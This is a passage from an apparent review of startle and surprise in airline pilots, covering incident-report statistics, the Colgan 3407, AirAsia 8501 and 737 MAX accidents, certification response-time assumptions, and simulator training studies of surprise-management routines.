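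Such counts depend heavily on the search terms. Sharma and Ganuthula (2026), in *Human Factors Associated With Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation*, searched 38,655 of NASA's reports from 2012 to 2022 for a longer list of terms that included "froze", "panic" and "overwhelmed". That list flagged 2,642 reports, or 6.8%, while a stricter list of eight terms flagged only 2.7%. Two researchers checked 150 of the reports flagged by the longer list and judged 83% to be genuine matches, 6% false matches and the rest ambiguous.

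Pilots had lost control of the aircraft in 7.1% of the flagged reports and 3.0% of the others. This is compatible with the clean record of Rivera's 49 cases, because the longer list mixes startle, surprise and general distress, and losing control may itself have led some pilots to write "panic". Emergency landings were less common in the flagged reports (6.7% against 9.1%), perhaps because many such landings follow a fault that the crew has had time to understand.

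### What surprises pilots, and how often

Kochan, Breiter and Jentsch examined incident and accident reports from three US databases in a 2004 analysis, which Talone and colleagues summarise. Many of the surprises had little to do with alarms. The analysis grouped their sources into the state of the aircraft, the weather and other surroundings, the instructions or actions of other people, and the sudden appearance of other aircraft. Most cases began with something routine in an unusual context, such as an instruction to circle and wait, which is ordinary in a storm but unexpected on a clear day.

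In a follow-up, *Surprise and Unexpectedness in Flying*, Kochan, Breiter and Jentsch (2005) concluded that surprise can worsen the outcome of a flight, but this finding doesn't show how often it does. Landman (2017) cites their earlier work for the view that surprise is inconsequential in most cases.

Automation often surprises pilots, but autopilot disconnections account for only a small share of these surprises. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, found 234 reports from US airline crews in 2012 in which the automation did something unexpected. The autopilot disconnected in 11 of them, three times in cruise. Far more often, the aeroplane left its intended height, speed or course, commonly because a pilot had programmed the automation incorrectly. Figures for "automation surprise" are therefore mostly about a different problem from the one the crew of Flight 447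 faced.

Surveys can capture events that nobody reported. *Models of Automation Surprise* (de Boer and Dekker, 2017) draws on a questionnaire that 200 Dutch airline pilots completed anonymously. The questionnaire asked about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 described an event. *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts's original analysis of the survey, reports an average of about three surprises a year per pilot. The typical respondent made 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise per hundred flights.

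In 90% of cases, the surprise did not lead to an undesired aircraft state (the aeroplane being somewhere it shouldn't be, or flying in a way it shouldn't). One event damaged an aircraft. De Boer and Dekker estimate that a pilot has an automation surprise serious enough to report about once every three years. On these figures, a reporting system would miss around nine in ten automation surprises even if pilots filed every report they should.

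Many of the surprises were probably slight. One pilot said that when the crew programs a new approach, the aeroplane can turn back towards an earlier point on the route, and that although the reason is clear, "a fraction of a second you are still surprised". Such an event needs hardly any reframing, but it counts as one automation surprise, the same as a baffling failure over the ocean.

De Boer and Dekker also used the survey to compare two explanations of automation surprise. The first is that pilots become complacent, trusting the automation too much and no longer checking it. The second is similar to Landman's account, in which the pilot's frame no longer fits the situation. They favour the second, partly because 59% of the pilots trusted the automation as much after the surprise as before, and 89% said they had noticed the problem themselves.

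The survey's evidence on causes is less persuasive. Pilots could name several causes, and 63% named a system malfunction. De Boer and Dekker infer that these pilots misunderstood the system, because real malfunctions are rare. That may be right, but only 19% of the pilots cited their own lack of knowledge, and 12% cited complacency or too much trust.

The pilots in the survey said they noticed most problems themselves, but this may also be an overstatement. None of them said that air traffic control had discovered the problem. In the reports Trippe and Mauro studied, controllers noticed the problem before the pilots, or at the same time, in 20% of all cases and in 69% of cases where the aeroplane went off course. Pilots may better remember the problems they noticed themselves, which would lead the survey to understate the controllers' share. They may also be more likely to file a report when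 a controller has caught them off course, in which case the reports would overstate it.

### Why a count cannot measure a delay

To measure how much surprise slows a response, we need to know when the warning began, when the pilot acted, and how long the same action takes when the pilot expects the warning. Landman's simulator experiment recorded all three. A written report seldom gives reliable times, and it cannot show how long the pilot would have taken in the same event without the surprise.

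Pilots can only roughly estimate their own delays. Sharma and Ganuthula mention their earlier survey of 44 experienced airline pilots, in which 70% reported being startled in flight and recovery times ranged from seconds to several minutes. The pilots had not timed their recoveries, and "recovery" might mean a calmer pulse for one pilot and a full understanding of the problem for another.

Comparing the outcomes of reported flights with and without surprise doesn't show whether surprise is dangerous, because surprise and its consequences both affect which flights pilots report. Suppose surprise had no effect on safety, and pilots lost control on 10 of 1,000 surprising flights and 10 of 1,000 unsurprising ones. If they reported all 20 losses of control, along with 100 of the other surprising flights and 20 of the other unsurprising ones, loss of control would appear in 9% of the surprise reports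 and 33% of the rest. Surprise would seem to protect pilots. Different reporting habits could make it look dangerous instead.

Voluntary reports and surveys also come only from pilots who survived. If surprise usually delays pilots by a few seconds but occasionally leaves them confused until they crash, the worst delays will be missing. The average delay in these accounts would then be too low, and collecting more of them would not correct it.

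The BEA's thirteen events come closest to a measurement on real flights, because the recorders timed the crews' actions. The five crews who left the thrust locked for more than a minute were slow to adjust it by the procedure's standard. But there is no recording of the same crews handling a failure they expected, and some may have left the thrust alone because the aeroplane was flying steadily.

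## Other accidents and the response times that certification assumes

Two crews at the US airline Colgan Air got the same unexpected stall warning about a month apart in early 2009. This is about as close as real flights come to a controlled comparison. One crew recovered and landed, but the other crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

### Colgan Air 3407: a wrong response in 0.4 seconds

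Flight 3407, a Bombardier Q400 propeller airliner, left Newark on the night of 12 February 2009. The Q400 has a switch that makes the stall warning sound earlier in icy conditions, when a wing may stall at a higher speed. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), the switch was on and raised the warning speed by 15 knots. But the first officer had left icing out of her request for landing data, so the pilots planned to land at 118 knots instead of the correct 138. With those settings, the warning would sound before the aeroplane had slowed to its landing speed.

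The captain was flying too fast for that stage of the approach, so he cut the power to near idle and called for the landing gear. As the speed fell, the autopilot raised the nose to hold altitude. A red and black strip marking the warning speed rose on both speed displays for 18 seconds, and the speed digits turned red. Neither pilot reacted. The first officer was busy with the gear, the radio and the flaps, and the NTSB could not establish where the captain was looking.

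| Seconds after the warning | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The control column shakes at 131 knots. The autopilot disconnects and its horn starts. |
| 0.4 | The captain pulls the column back, with a force of 37 pounds. |
| 1.4 | He adds power, but less than the procedure requires. |
| About 7 | The wing has stalled, and an automatic device pushes the column forward. He pulls against it with 41 pounds. The first officer retracts the flaps unasked. |
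| About 13 | The device pushes again, and he pulls with 90 pounds. |
| About 23 | It pushes a third time, and he pulls with 160 pounds. |
| About 27 | The recording ends. |

When the warning sounded, the aeroplane was flying about 20 knots above its stall speed of 111 knots, according to the FAA's *Bombardier DHC-8-400*. The captain pulled back and stalled the wing. The NTSB found in simulations that the aeroplane could easily have returned to safe flight if he had held the nose angle or the height constant.

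The NTSB concluded that the captain should have responded automatically, and that his actual response was "consistent with startle and confusion". The timing of the first pull supports this, because Martin estimates that a person needs about half a second to assess a threat properly, and the captain moved sooner than that. His hands were probably on or near the column, and the NTSB couldn't tell whether the first pull was just a rough grab at it.

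The later pulls are harder to attribute to a reflex, because they came 7 to 23 seconds after the warning and grew stronger. The captain never made the required "stall" call or silenced the autopilot horn, and neither pilot mentioned airspeed. Confusion seems to describe this part of the accident better than startle does.

#### Rival explanations

Ice can also stall an aeroplane's tail, which makes the nose drop. The remedy is to pull back and reduce the flaps, as this crew did, and both pilots had seen a NASA training video that taught it. The NTSB thought it unlikely that the captain was deliberately following the video. He had never practised the technique, the signs of a tail stall were absent, and he would have had only four-tenths of a second to diagnose one. But the NTSB did not rule out that the first officer was thinking of a tail stall when she retracted the flaps.

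The captain had a history of failed flying tests and had relied heavily on the autopilot. However, he had practised recovering from the approach to a stall several times at Colgan, with no recorded problems. None of those exercises included surprise or an autopilot disconnection.

Both pilots were probably tired. The captain had spent the night in the airline's crew room, where he logged into a computer at 3:10 a.m. and again at 7:26. He had been awake for at least 15 hours when the aeroplane crashed. The first officer had travelled overnight from Seattle. The NTSB concluded that fatigue probably impaired them, but could not determine how much, because rested pilots have made the same errors. AVweb's *NTSB Concludes Pilot's Actions Caused Colgan Crash* reports that the board's members disagreed on whether to call fatigue a contributing factor.

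The crew of the second Colgan flight, approaching Burlington, Vermont, had also lost track of the icing switch and missed the rising strip. When the column shook, the captain pushed forward and applied full power, and the warning stopped. So a wrong response to the warning was not inevitable. But she was already flying by hand, so she did not have to take over suddenly from an autopilot, and we don't know whether she was startled.

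### AirAsia 8501: nine seconds without a response

AirAsia 8501, an Airbus A320, crashed into the Karimata Strait off Indonesia on 28 December 2014, killing all 162 people on board. Like Air France 447, it stalled after its autopilot disconnected at cruising altitude, but iced speed probes played no part. In its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015), Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) traced the first fault to a cracked solder joint in the unit that limits how far the rudder can move.

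The crack set off the same caution four times in 15 minutes. The first three times, the crew reset two computers with push-buttons, following the instructions on the fault screen. After the fourth, the flight data were consistent with someone cutting the computers' power at the circuit breakers instead. The captain had watched an engineer do this on the ground three days earlier. Cutting the power in flight disconnected the autopilot and autothrust, removed the computers' protection against stalling and left the rudder 2 degrees off centre. The aeroplane began to roll left at 6 degrees a second, about twice the normal rate.

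The co-pilot, who had 2,247 flying hours, was the pilot flying. The captain, who had 20,537, was monitoring. Neither touched his sidestick for nine seconds, by which time the aeroplane was banked 54 degrees. KNKT thinks the co-pilot was probably not looking at his main display, though it could not establish where he was looking. The second computer regained power about ten seconds after the autopilot disconnected, which required someone to push in its breaker behind the co-pilot's seat. At least one pilot was therefore probably still dealing with the original fault while the aeroplane rolled.

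The co-pilot then moved his stick back and hard to the right. At about the same moment, the captain said "Oh my God". The aircraft rolled most of the way back to level within two seconds, which may have given the co-pilot a false sensation of rolling too far right. He pushed the stick fully left, and the bank increased again to 53 degrees. KNKT suggests he was disoriented.

The co-pilot responded correctly to the first stall warning, 13 seconds after the disconnection. He moved the stick forward and the warning stopped within a second. Then he pulled back again, and the aeroplane climbed at up to 11,000 feet a minute. The captain said "level" four times, probably meaning the wings, and then "pull down". The second instruction was ambiguous because pulling the stick raises the nose. The co-pilot pulled harder after hearing it. The stall warning returned 34 seconds after the disconnection and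 continued almost without a break until the aeroplane hit the sea.

The captain eventually pushed his own stick forward, but the A320 adds the two pilots' inputs, and the co-pilot was pulling almost fully back. A pilot can take priority by pressing a button on the stick, but must hold it for 40 seconds to lock out the other stick. The captain held it for two seconds, and later for five. The stall warning also suppressed the spoken alert that both pilots were moving their sticks.

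KNKT says the co-pilot "might have been startled" when he realised how far the aeroplane had banked. Startle could explain a violent first input, but not his inaction in the nine seconds before it, when he had apparently not noticed the roll. It also doesn't explain well why he held the stick back for most of the next three and a half minutes. Landman would question whether suddenly realising that something is badly wrong counts as startle. Disorientation explains the reversed roll better, and the captain's instructions may have drawn the co-pilot's attention to the wings and away from the nose.

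Both pilots had trained in stall recovery. The captain had also practised recovering from extreme attitudes in a Boeing 737 simulator, but not in an A320. KNKT says that by the time the angle of attack reached 40 degrees, the situation was beyond anything in airline training.

### The 737 MAX: one bad sensor and many alarms

The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents began with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which the pilots could not see working. When the angle of attack seemed too high, MCAS automatically lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and in the original design it relied on a single sensor at a time. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with trim switches on their control wheels, but if the angle still appeared too high, MCAS acted again five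 seconds later.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes both accidents based on the preliminary reports. Lion Air 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than its right. As the aeroplane lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, falsely warning of a stall, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds.

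The crew trimmed the nose back up, and MCAS lowered it again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting, although there is no sign that they knew this. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but the last few only partly. They had clearly noticed the nose going down and were correcting it sensibly, but they did not stop what was causing it.

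A different crew had flown the same aeroplane with the same fault on its previous flight. After several rounds of trimming, that captain turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he turned it off again for the rest of the flight. The crew's safe landing shows that pilots could recover without diagnosing the faulty sensor, but not that they could do so immediately.

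In November 2018, the FAA told 737 MAX operators what a faulty sensor could do and instructed pilots to leave the cutout switches in the cutout position after using them. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Its left sensor was reading 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew faced another false stall warning, conflicting displays and a general caution alert.

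MCAS lowered the nose for nine seconds. The captain began to trim it back about three seconds later, or 12 seconds after the movement began. He may have pulled on the column sooner. After a second MCAS movement, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the aeroplane was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling to stay level. About half a minute before impact, someone briefly used the electric trim, which suggests that the switches were back on. MCAS acted again, and the aeroplane dived.

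### How the accidents compare

| | Colgan 3407 | AirAsia 8501 | 737 MAX accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | Column back after 0.4 seconds | Stick back and right after 9 seconds | Nose-up trim, about 12 seconds after MCAS began on Ethiopian 302 |
| Startle | Investigators call the response consistent with it | Investigators call it possible | The NTSB did not assess it |
| Surprise | Very likely: neither pilot reacted to 18 seconds of signs | Very likely: neither pilot countered the roll at first | Very likely: several alarms, then unexplained nose-down movements |
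| Training | Practised stalls, but without surprise | Practised stalls; the captain had no A320 training in extreme attitudes | A procedure existed, but the alarms pointed to others as well |
| Fatigue | Likely, effect unknown | Not among the contributing factors | The NTSB did not assess it |
| Misleading indications | A stall warning set to sound early | A repeated caution about a minor fault | False stall warning; wrong speed and altitude on one side |

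Surprise is the only one of these factors that probably affected every crew, but it affected them differently. The Colgan captain acted before he could have understood the warning. The AirAsia co-pilot acted late, then responded correctly once before returning to the wrong response. The 737 MAX crews repeatedly made a reasonable correction to a problem they had not identified.

The AirAsia crew lost control even though their stall warning was correct and, unlike Air France 447's, did not switch off misleadingly. This kind of accident can therefore happen without misleading indications. Such indications probably mattered most in the 737 MAX, where pilots had to deal with a false stall warning and disagreeing speeds as well as the trim. Startle is a poor main explanation for the Lion Air crash, because that crew was still countering MCAS minutes after the first alarm.

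### Is "startle" just a label for a bad response?

No recorder measures startle, and investigators look for it after they know that the pilots responded badly. This makes it easy to argue in a circle, by saying that a captain pulled back because he was startled and then citing the pull as evidence that he was startled. The Flight Safety Foundation, for example, says that in recent fatal accidents where crews acted late or wrongly, the pilots "became very surprised and/or overwhelmed". If the late or wrong actions are the only evidence that the pilots were surprised, then surprise can't explain those actions.

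Hindsight also affects which flights are examined for startle. Nobody seems to have asked whether the Burlington captain was startled, because she responded correctly. If startled pilots usually recover, a collection of accident reports will make startle look far more dangerous than it is.

One reply is that recordings contain indirect evidence of startle besides the wrong response itself. A startled pilot is likely to act very soon after a sudden stimulus and use more force than the task needs. They may also leave out well-practised words and steps, or cry out. Investigators can look for these signs without assuming that the action was a mistake.

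By this standard, the Colgan evidence is fairly good for the first second or two. The captain responded to a sudden stimulus within half a second, pulled hard and omitted calls he had practised. The AirAsia evidence is weaker. The captain's exclamation is a real sign of alarm, but the co-pilot moved the stick. The co-pilot's first input came nine seconds after the autopilot alarm, so any startle probably came from noticing the bank angle, and the recordings don't show when he noticed it. For the 737 MAX, the NTSB's 2019 account includes no speech or control forces that would settle the question.

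Even good indirect evidence can't distinguish startle from haste or an ordinary rough grab at the controls. It would be more convincing if analysts judged the recordings without knowing how the flights ended, and included flights that landed safely. The investigators' phrase "consistent with startle" is suitably cautious, since it means that startle could have produced the behaviour. In its formal probable cause for Colgan 3407, the NTSB cited the captain's "inappropriate response" to the warning and did not mention startle.

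### The pilot that certification assumes

Aircraft designers have to predict how pilots will respond to failures. To certify an airliner, a manufacturer lists the ways each system can fail and classifies the effects of each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The more severe the class, the rarer the failure must be and the more protection the design needs.

A failure's severity class often depends on how the pilot responds. If the stabiliser moves by itself, the pilot may have only some extra work if they stop it within a few seconds, but the aeroplane may crash if they don't. A manufacturer that assumes a prompt, correct response can therefore put the failure in a milder class, and may not have to add a second sensor or a clearer warning.

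Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning that it should be a remote possibility and might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it using the controls in the normal way, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the column and follow their memorised procedures. Boeing told the NTSB that it used these assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

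The US House of Representatives' transport committee, which investigated the 737 MAX, put the assumed "immediate" response at four seconds in its 2020 report. It also found that in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. On Ethiopian 302, the captain first used the trim about 12 seconds after MCAS began to act, three times the assumed figure, although this leaves out anything he may have done with the column.

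#### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator. The simulator moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose going down. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement, so the column did not shake and the pilots got no alerts that speed and altitude readings disagreed. They faced a single, fairly obvious problem, while the accident crews had to find the same problem among several others.

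The NTSB's main criticism in 2019 was that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how multiple alerts affect pilots' responses. Each alert can be accurate about its own system and still make it harder for pilots to decide what to do first. The NTSB compared this with Air France 447, whose crew read a changing list of fault messages, none of which identified the blocked probes. After that accident, the BEA had asked European regulators to study a dedicated warning for such failures. That recommendation was closed in February 2019, with the response rated "partially adequate".

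NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the pilots had not responded as Boeing and the FAA had expected, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. He also stressed that the NTSB had not analysed the accident pilots' actions. The board's criticism therefore doesn't depend on whether those pilots were startled or could have done better. Boeing had tested an easier problem than the one the failure would produce, which would have been a flaw even if both crews had recovered.

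A certification assumption has to hold for nearly every crew. The earlier Lion Air crew did find the correct procedure, which could be said in Boeing's defence, but only after several rounds of trimming. The FAA's guidance also let manufacturers rely on correct responses partly because manufacturers were supposed to design warnings and controls that minimise crew errors.

A time limit would not have revealed all of these failures. The Colgan captain responded quickly enough to meet almost any limit. The Lion Air crew repeatedly countered MCAS but did not turn it off. A useful test has to measure both how soon pilots first move the controls and how long they take to start the right procedure with all the alarms sounding.

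### What is known about response times

The FAA-funded review by Hancock and colleagues gives designers no standard response time for unexpected events. It suggests measuring how long pilots take to notice a problem, find a solution and carry it out. It helps to separate these stages because crews can have trouble at different ones. On AirAsia 8501, much of the first nine seconds probably passed before the crew noticed the roll. Lion Air 610's crew noticed the nose-down movement but never found a lasting solution.

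According to the review, a failure can also develop for some time before the crew recognises it, and they are surprised only when they do. The measured delay therefore depends on which event it is measured from. The Colgan captain responded 0.4 seconds after the stall warning, but more than 18 seconds after the first sign of low speed appeared on his display. Delays measured in certification tests can also leave out most of the time needed to notice a failure if the pilots already know what to look for.

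Hancock and colleagues judge the observed effect of startle itself to be "small at best" and advise against training aimed specifically at it. They base this on surveys of events, which, like Rivera's reports, can show that startle is seldom a serious problem but may miss a rare startle that contributes to a crash. The review found no validated way to assess how well pilots cope with unexpected events, so it is hard to see how a manufacturer could have justified a precise figure.

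Measured response times also depend on which pilots a manufacturer tests. In a study of 16 pilots in an A320 simulator, airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to signs of unreliable airspeed, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Managing the Unexpected*. The sample is too small to give a reliable ratio, but the direction is plausible because test pilots routinely deal with failures. A response time that test pilots can meet may therefore be too short for airline pilots.

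Data from ordinary flights could help. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, says cockpit design and pilot training have relied on estimates or rules of thumb about pilots' performance. To measure responses in flight, its researchers searched five years of data from 30 million flights for events involving stalls or aircraft that came too close together. Such data include pilots who recovered, whom accident reports leave out, but they can't show what a pilot had noticed or expected.

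### US rules since 2019

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in 2019. It wanted Boeing, and then every manufacturer of US-certified airliners, to reconsider safety assessments that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and to take all the likely alerts into account when doing so. It also called for validated methods of testing such assumptions, and for systems that tell pilots which action to take first. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already found that the existing methods for assessing human error were not "very satisfactory".

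The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to return to service in November 2020 with a revised MCAS. The revised system compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the column. These changes make safety depend much less on how quickly pilots respond.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. After a two-year deadline, the Act allowed the FAA to certify a new airliner only if its alerting system distinguished warnings from less urgent messages and helped the crew decide what to do first. When the deadline arrived, Congress exempted designs already awaiting approval, including two more versions of the 737 MAX. In return, it required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stall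 warning.

The FAA also revised its general rule on safety assessments in August 2024. Under the new rule, no single failure may have a catastrophic result, however unlikely. That would strongly protect against another system that depends on one sensor, but only if the manufacturer classifies the failure as catastrophic. Boeing had classified unintended MCAS activation as merely "major" because it expected pilots to stop it in time.

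## Training pilots to respond after a surprise

To prepare pilots for surprises, airlines can vary the emergencies in simulator sessions so that fewer events on a real flight are completely new. In Landman's terms, this gives pilots more frames to draw on. Airlines can also teach a fixed routine for the seconds after any surprise, such as taking a breath and reading out the main instruments before deciding what to do. The routine is meant to lower stress and stop pilots from settling on a frame too early.

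### What the rules require

After the crashes of Air France 447 and Colgan 3407, regulators began to require training in preventing and recovering from upsets, which are unintended departures from normal flight, such as a stall or a very steep bank. *Negative transfer of training* (Landman, Mol and colleagues, 2022) reports that the US rules, in force since March 2019, include hands-on practice of stall recovery in a simulator.

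EASA, the European aviation regulator, also requires airlines to cover startle and surprise in three parts of pilot training: upset training, crew resource management (how pilots communicate and share work) and evidence-based training, which builds exercises around the skills that accident and flight data show crews need.

These rules came before there was good evidence on how to meet them. EASA's 2018 study described knowledge of effective training as limited, and in *Easy as ABC*, Piras, Landman and colleagues (2023) still found too little data. Instructors usually explain upset exercises in advance, as Vlaskamp and colleagues point out, so a pilot can recover from many simulated stalls without ever facing an unexpected one.

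### Practice with varied emergencies

Casner's experiment suggested that predictable drills produce skills that work only in the familiar version of an emergency. In 2018, Landman and colleagues tested a remedy with two groups of ten airline pilots, who flew a simulated light twin-propeller aeroplane.

Both groups practised for about 30 minutes, flying 14 short runs with an engine or rudder failure that made the aeroplane pull to one side. The instructor told the predictable group beforehand what would fail and how to respond, and these pilots repeated one kind of failure before moving on to the next. Pilots in the varied group knew only that something would go wrong. The type of failure, its timing, the side of the aeroplane affected and the wind kept changing. The instructor explained each failure only after the pilot's first attempt at it.

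The main test combined these problems in a new way. On take-off from an unfamiliar airport, the right engine gradually lost more than half its thrust, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Below 80 knots, the controls could no longer counter the uneven thrust. If a pilot slowed down to land and then added power, the aircraft could roll out of control. To land safely, pilots had to keep their speed up or descend steeply with little power, and neither group had practised this.

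Nine of the ten pilots in the varied group landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the predictable group, a difference of 70 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 27 to 86). Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. Pilots in the varied group were also using much less power when they reached 80 knots (19% of maximum against 56%, d = 1.3). They found the failures easier to understand (d = 1.3) and less surprising (d = 1.1), but were no quicker to name the engine failure. The training seems to have improved their response to the problem more than how soon they spotted it.

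Just before this test, every pilot faced a false airspeed reading, which neither group had practised. The researchers included this event to check that the groups were otherwise alike. The varied group took an average of 118 seconds to identify the false reading and the predictable group took 136, but the difference was not significant. This result also suggests that varied practice with engines and rudders doesn't make pilots much better at handling surprises in general, although with nine usable times in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

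We can't tell which part of the varied training helped. The pilots had less warning, but they also flew at more speeds and in more kinds of weather, so they learned more about how the aeroplane behaved. Three of them lost roll control during practice, which may have been a memorable lesson. The difference in landings was still significant when those three were excluded.

### Flying into a stall, or starting in one

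Surprise is harder to build into stall practice, because someone has to get the aeroplane into the stall first. If the pilots do it themselves, they know what is coming, and they have to ignore the very warnings they are supposed to obey. Some training experts fear that this teaches pilots to ignore alarms, as Landman, Mol and colleagues (2023) explain in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*

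The Dutch research organisation TNO tested this with 40 airline pilots in the Desdemona simulator, and the FAA republished the report in 2022. Pilots in the "dynamic" group slowed the aeroplane themselves, let the warnings build up to an agreed point and then recovered. Pilots in the "freeze" group looked at a simulation paused at that point and recovered as soon as it started moving.

After half an hour of practice, both groups handled an announced stall better. Their average recovery time fell from 40 seconds to 36, and they lost about 2,800 feet instead of 3,200. They didn't react any faster. The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the simulator.

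The pilots then faced an unannounced stall. The dynamic group lowered the nose after an average of 2.4 seconds and the freeze group after 2.5. The groups also did not differ significantly in how much they had to correct their inputs, how stressed they felt or how they handled a later false stall warning. So there was no sign that flying past the alarms in training had made pilots slow to respond to them. But with 20 pilots in each group, the main comparisons of stall recovery had only about a 68% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and could easily have missed a smaller harm.

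The groups did differ in how rushed they felt. The dynamic group's average rating of time pressure rose from 47 out of 100 in the announced stall to 66 in the surprise stall, while the freeze group's barely changed (52 to 53). Landman and colleagues therefore advise against practising stalls only at the pilot's own pace, because a real stall may then feel overwhelmingly fast. This precaution is reasonable, but the pilots who felt more rushed did not fly measurably worse.

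Flying into the stall may have had an advantage too. In a separate test, four pilots in the freeze group mistook the shaking caused by excessive speed for a stall, while none in the dynamic group did. The Air France 447 investigation suggested that this confusion can be dangerous. The dynamic group also scored better overall across the test's six situations, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

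The researchers recommend combining the methods. Pilots would fly into some stalls themselves to learn the signs. For other stalls, they would close their eyes while the instructor stalled the aeroplane, then open them and take over. Many of the pilots had also asked for a mixture.

A more worrying result came from the same session, when a ground-proximity warning went off unexpectedly and the pilots had to climb away from a mountain. Four of them, two from each group, let the speed fall so far that the control column shook, and two of those four hit the ground. All of them had just spent half an hour practising stall recovery, but they had done so in stall exercises. Here the stall developed while they were trying to clear the mountain.

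### Routines for the first seconds

Pilots can't rehearse every emergency, so several researchers and airlines have developed short routines for any surprising event. The table lists the steps in four of these routines.

| Routine | Steps |
|---|---|
| PPLA | Bring the nose to the horizon; set power to 80%; level the wings; analyse the problem, then decide |
| COOL | *Calm down*: breathe deeply, sit up, relax shoulders and hands. *Observe*: read out the main instruments and say what the aeroplane is doing. *Outline*: form a diagnosis. *Lead*: make a plan and carry it out |
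| ABC | *Aviate*: make the flight path safe. *Breathe*: as in "calm down". *Check*: look over the instruments, without having to read them out |
| Reset | Announce a reset; press back into the seat; breathe slowly; tense and relax the arms and shoulders; check how the other pilot is doing |

PPLA starts with the aeroplane and COOL with the pilot's own body. That difference turns out to matter.

#### Gillen's trained and untrained crews

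*Training for Startle* (Jackman, 2017) describes a trial in which Mike Gillen, a United Airlines captain and human-factors researcher, tested PPLA with 40 two-pilot airline crews. About half the crews had a briefing and an hour of simulator practice, and the rest had no such training. Each crew then flew one of two scenarios, and assessors scored its performance from 1 (lost the aeroplane) to 5 (outstanding). A score of 3 met the FAA's standard for an airline pilot's licence.

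The high-altitude scenario resembled Air France 447, with iced speed probes, a disconnected autopilot and a brief stall warning. The 11 trained crews averaged 3.72 and the nine untrained crews 2.67. In the low-altitude scenario, pressure on the crews built up more slowly. They waited for bad weather to clear, began their approach with about 55 minutes of fuel and had to abandon it because of a landing-gear warning. The ten trained crews averaged 3.70 and the ten untrained crews 2.60. Both differences are large, at about one and a half standard deviations.

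The trained crews' higher scores may not be due to better control of startle. In the high-altitude scenario, PPLA's first steps are almost the same as the memory items for unreliable airspeed, so crews who had just practised them had in effect rehearsed the solution. This doesn't explain the scores in the low-altitude scenario, where managing time mattered more than controlling the aeroplane. But the trained crews also had an extra hour in the simulator, and Jackman does not report whether the assessors knew which crews had been trained. The extra hour or such knowledge could have raised the scores in both scenarios.

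The trial is evidence that training can improve a crew's response. It doesn't show that the routine would prevent a crash, because every crew recovered, including the untrained ones.

#### The European study

For EASA's 2018 study, the Netherlands Aerospace Centre and the airline KLM developed a routine and tried it with 40 KLM pilots in Boeing 737 and 747 simulators. After the training, the pilots were better at collecting information following an unexpected event. Classroom teaching combined with simulator coaching worked better than classroom teaching alone. The study found that the training fitted into an ordinary recurrent session, but pilots would need more repetition for it to stay effective.

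*The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots* (Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues, 2020) describes a routine that told pilots to call out facts without giving opinions. The study counted this as collecting information, so the researchers caution that the result shows that pilots learned the routine, and not necessarily that they made better decisions. The researchers had also asked the pilots to concentrate on performing the routine properly. The pilots liked it, rating it 8.3 out of 10 on average.

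### When a routine delays the flying

Landman and colleagues designed COOL to test whether a routine improves decisions. They gave 24 airline pilots the same briefing on startle and surprise and the same practice emergencies, but taught COOL to only 12 of them. They told these 12 to use it whenever something unusual happened, but only after taking any urgent action. All 12 agreed and said they had learned the same principle in their own training.

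Each pilot then flew alone through four emergencies, including a flap stuck on one wing and cargo that slid towards the tail on take-off. The researchers scored three parts of each response against a list of criteria.

| Part of the response | COOL group | Control group | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate control of the aeroplane | 55% | 78% | Yes (p = 0.02) |
| Diagnosis | 50% | 50% | No |
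| Later decisions | 60% | 34% | Yes (p = 0.005) |

COOL improved the pilots' later decisions but not their diagnoses. One of the better decisions was to fly a longer final approach to gain time, which more of them did. The pilots seem to have become more careful about a problem they still didn't fully understand. That caution may be more useful than a diagnosis when the cause is hard to find.

But the routine appears to have made their immediate flying worse. When the flap stuck, all 12 control pilots stopped the roll before the bank passed 40 degrees, but only eight of the COOL pilots did. The sliding cargo was the most serious case because it pushed the nose up violently. If the pilot didn't push it down quickly, the aeroplane could become too slow for the controls to lower the nose. Of the eight COOL pilots who had an upset in this scenario and whose recordings survived, five began reading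 out the instruments before they had recovered. One took a deep breath, reported a nose angle above 30 degrees and a stall warning, and only then started looking for a way to lower the nose.

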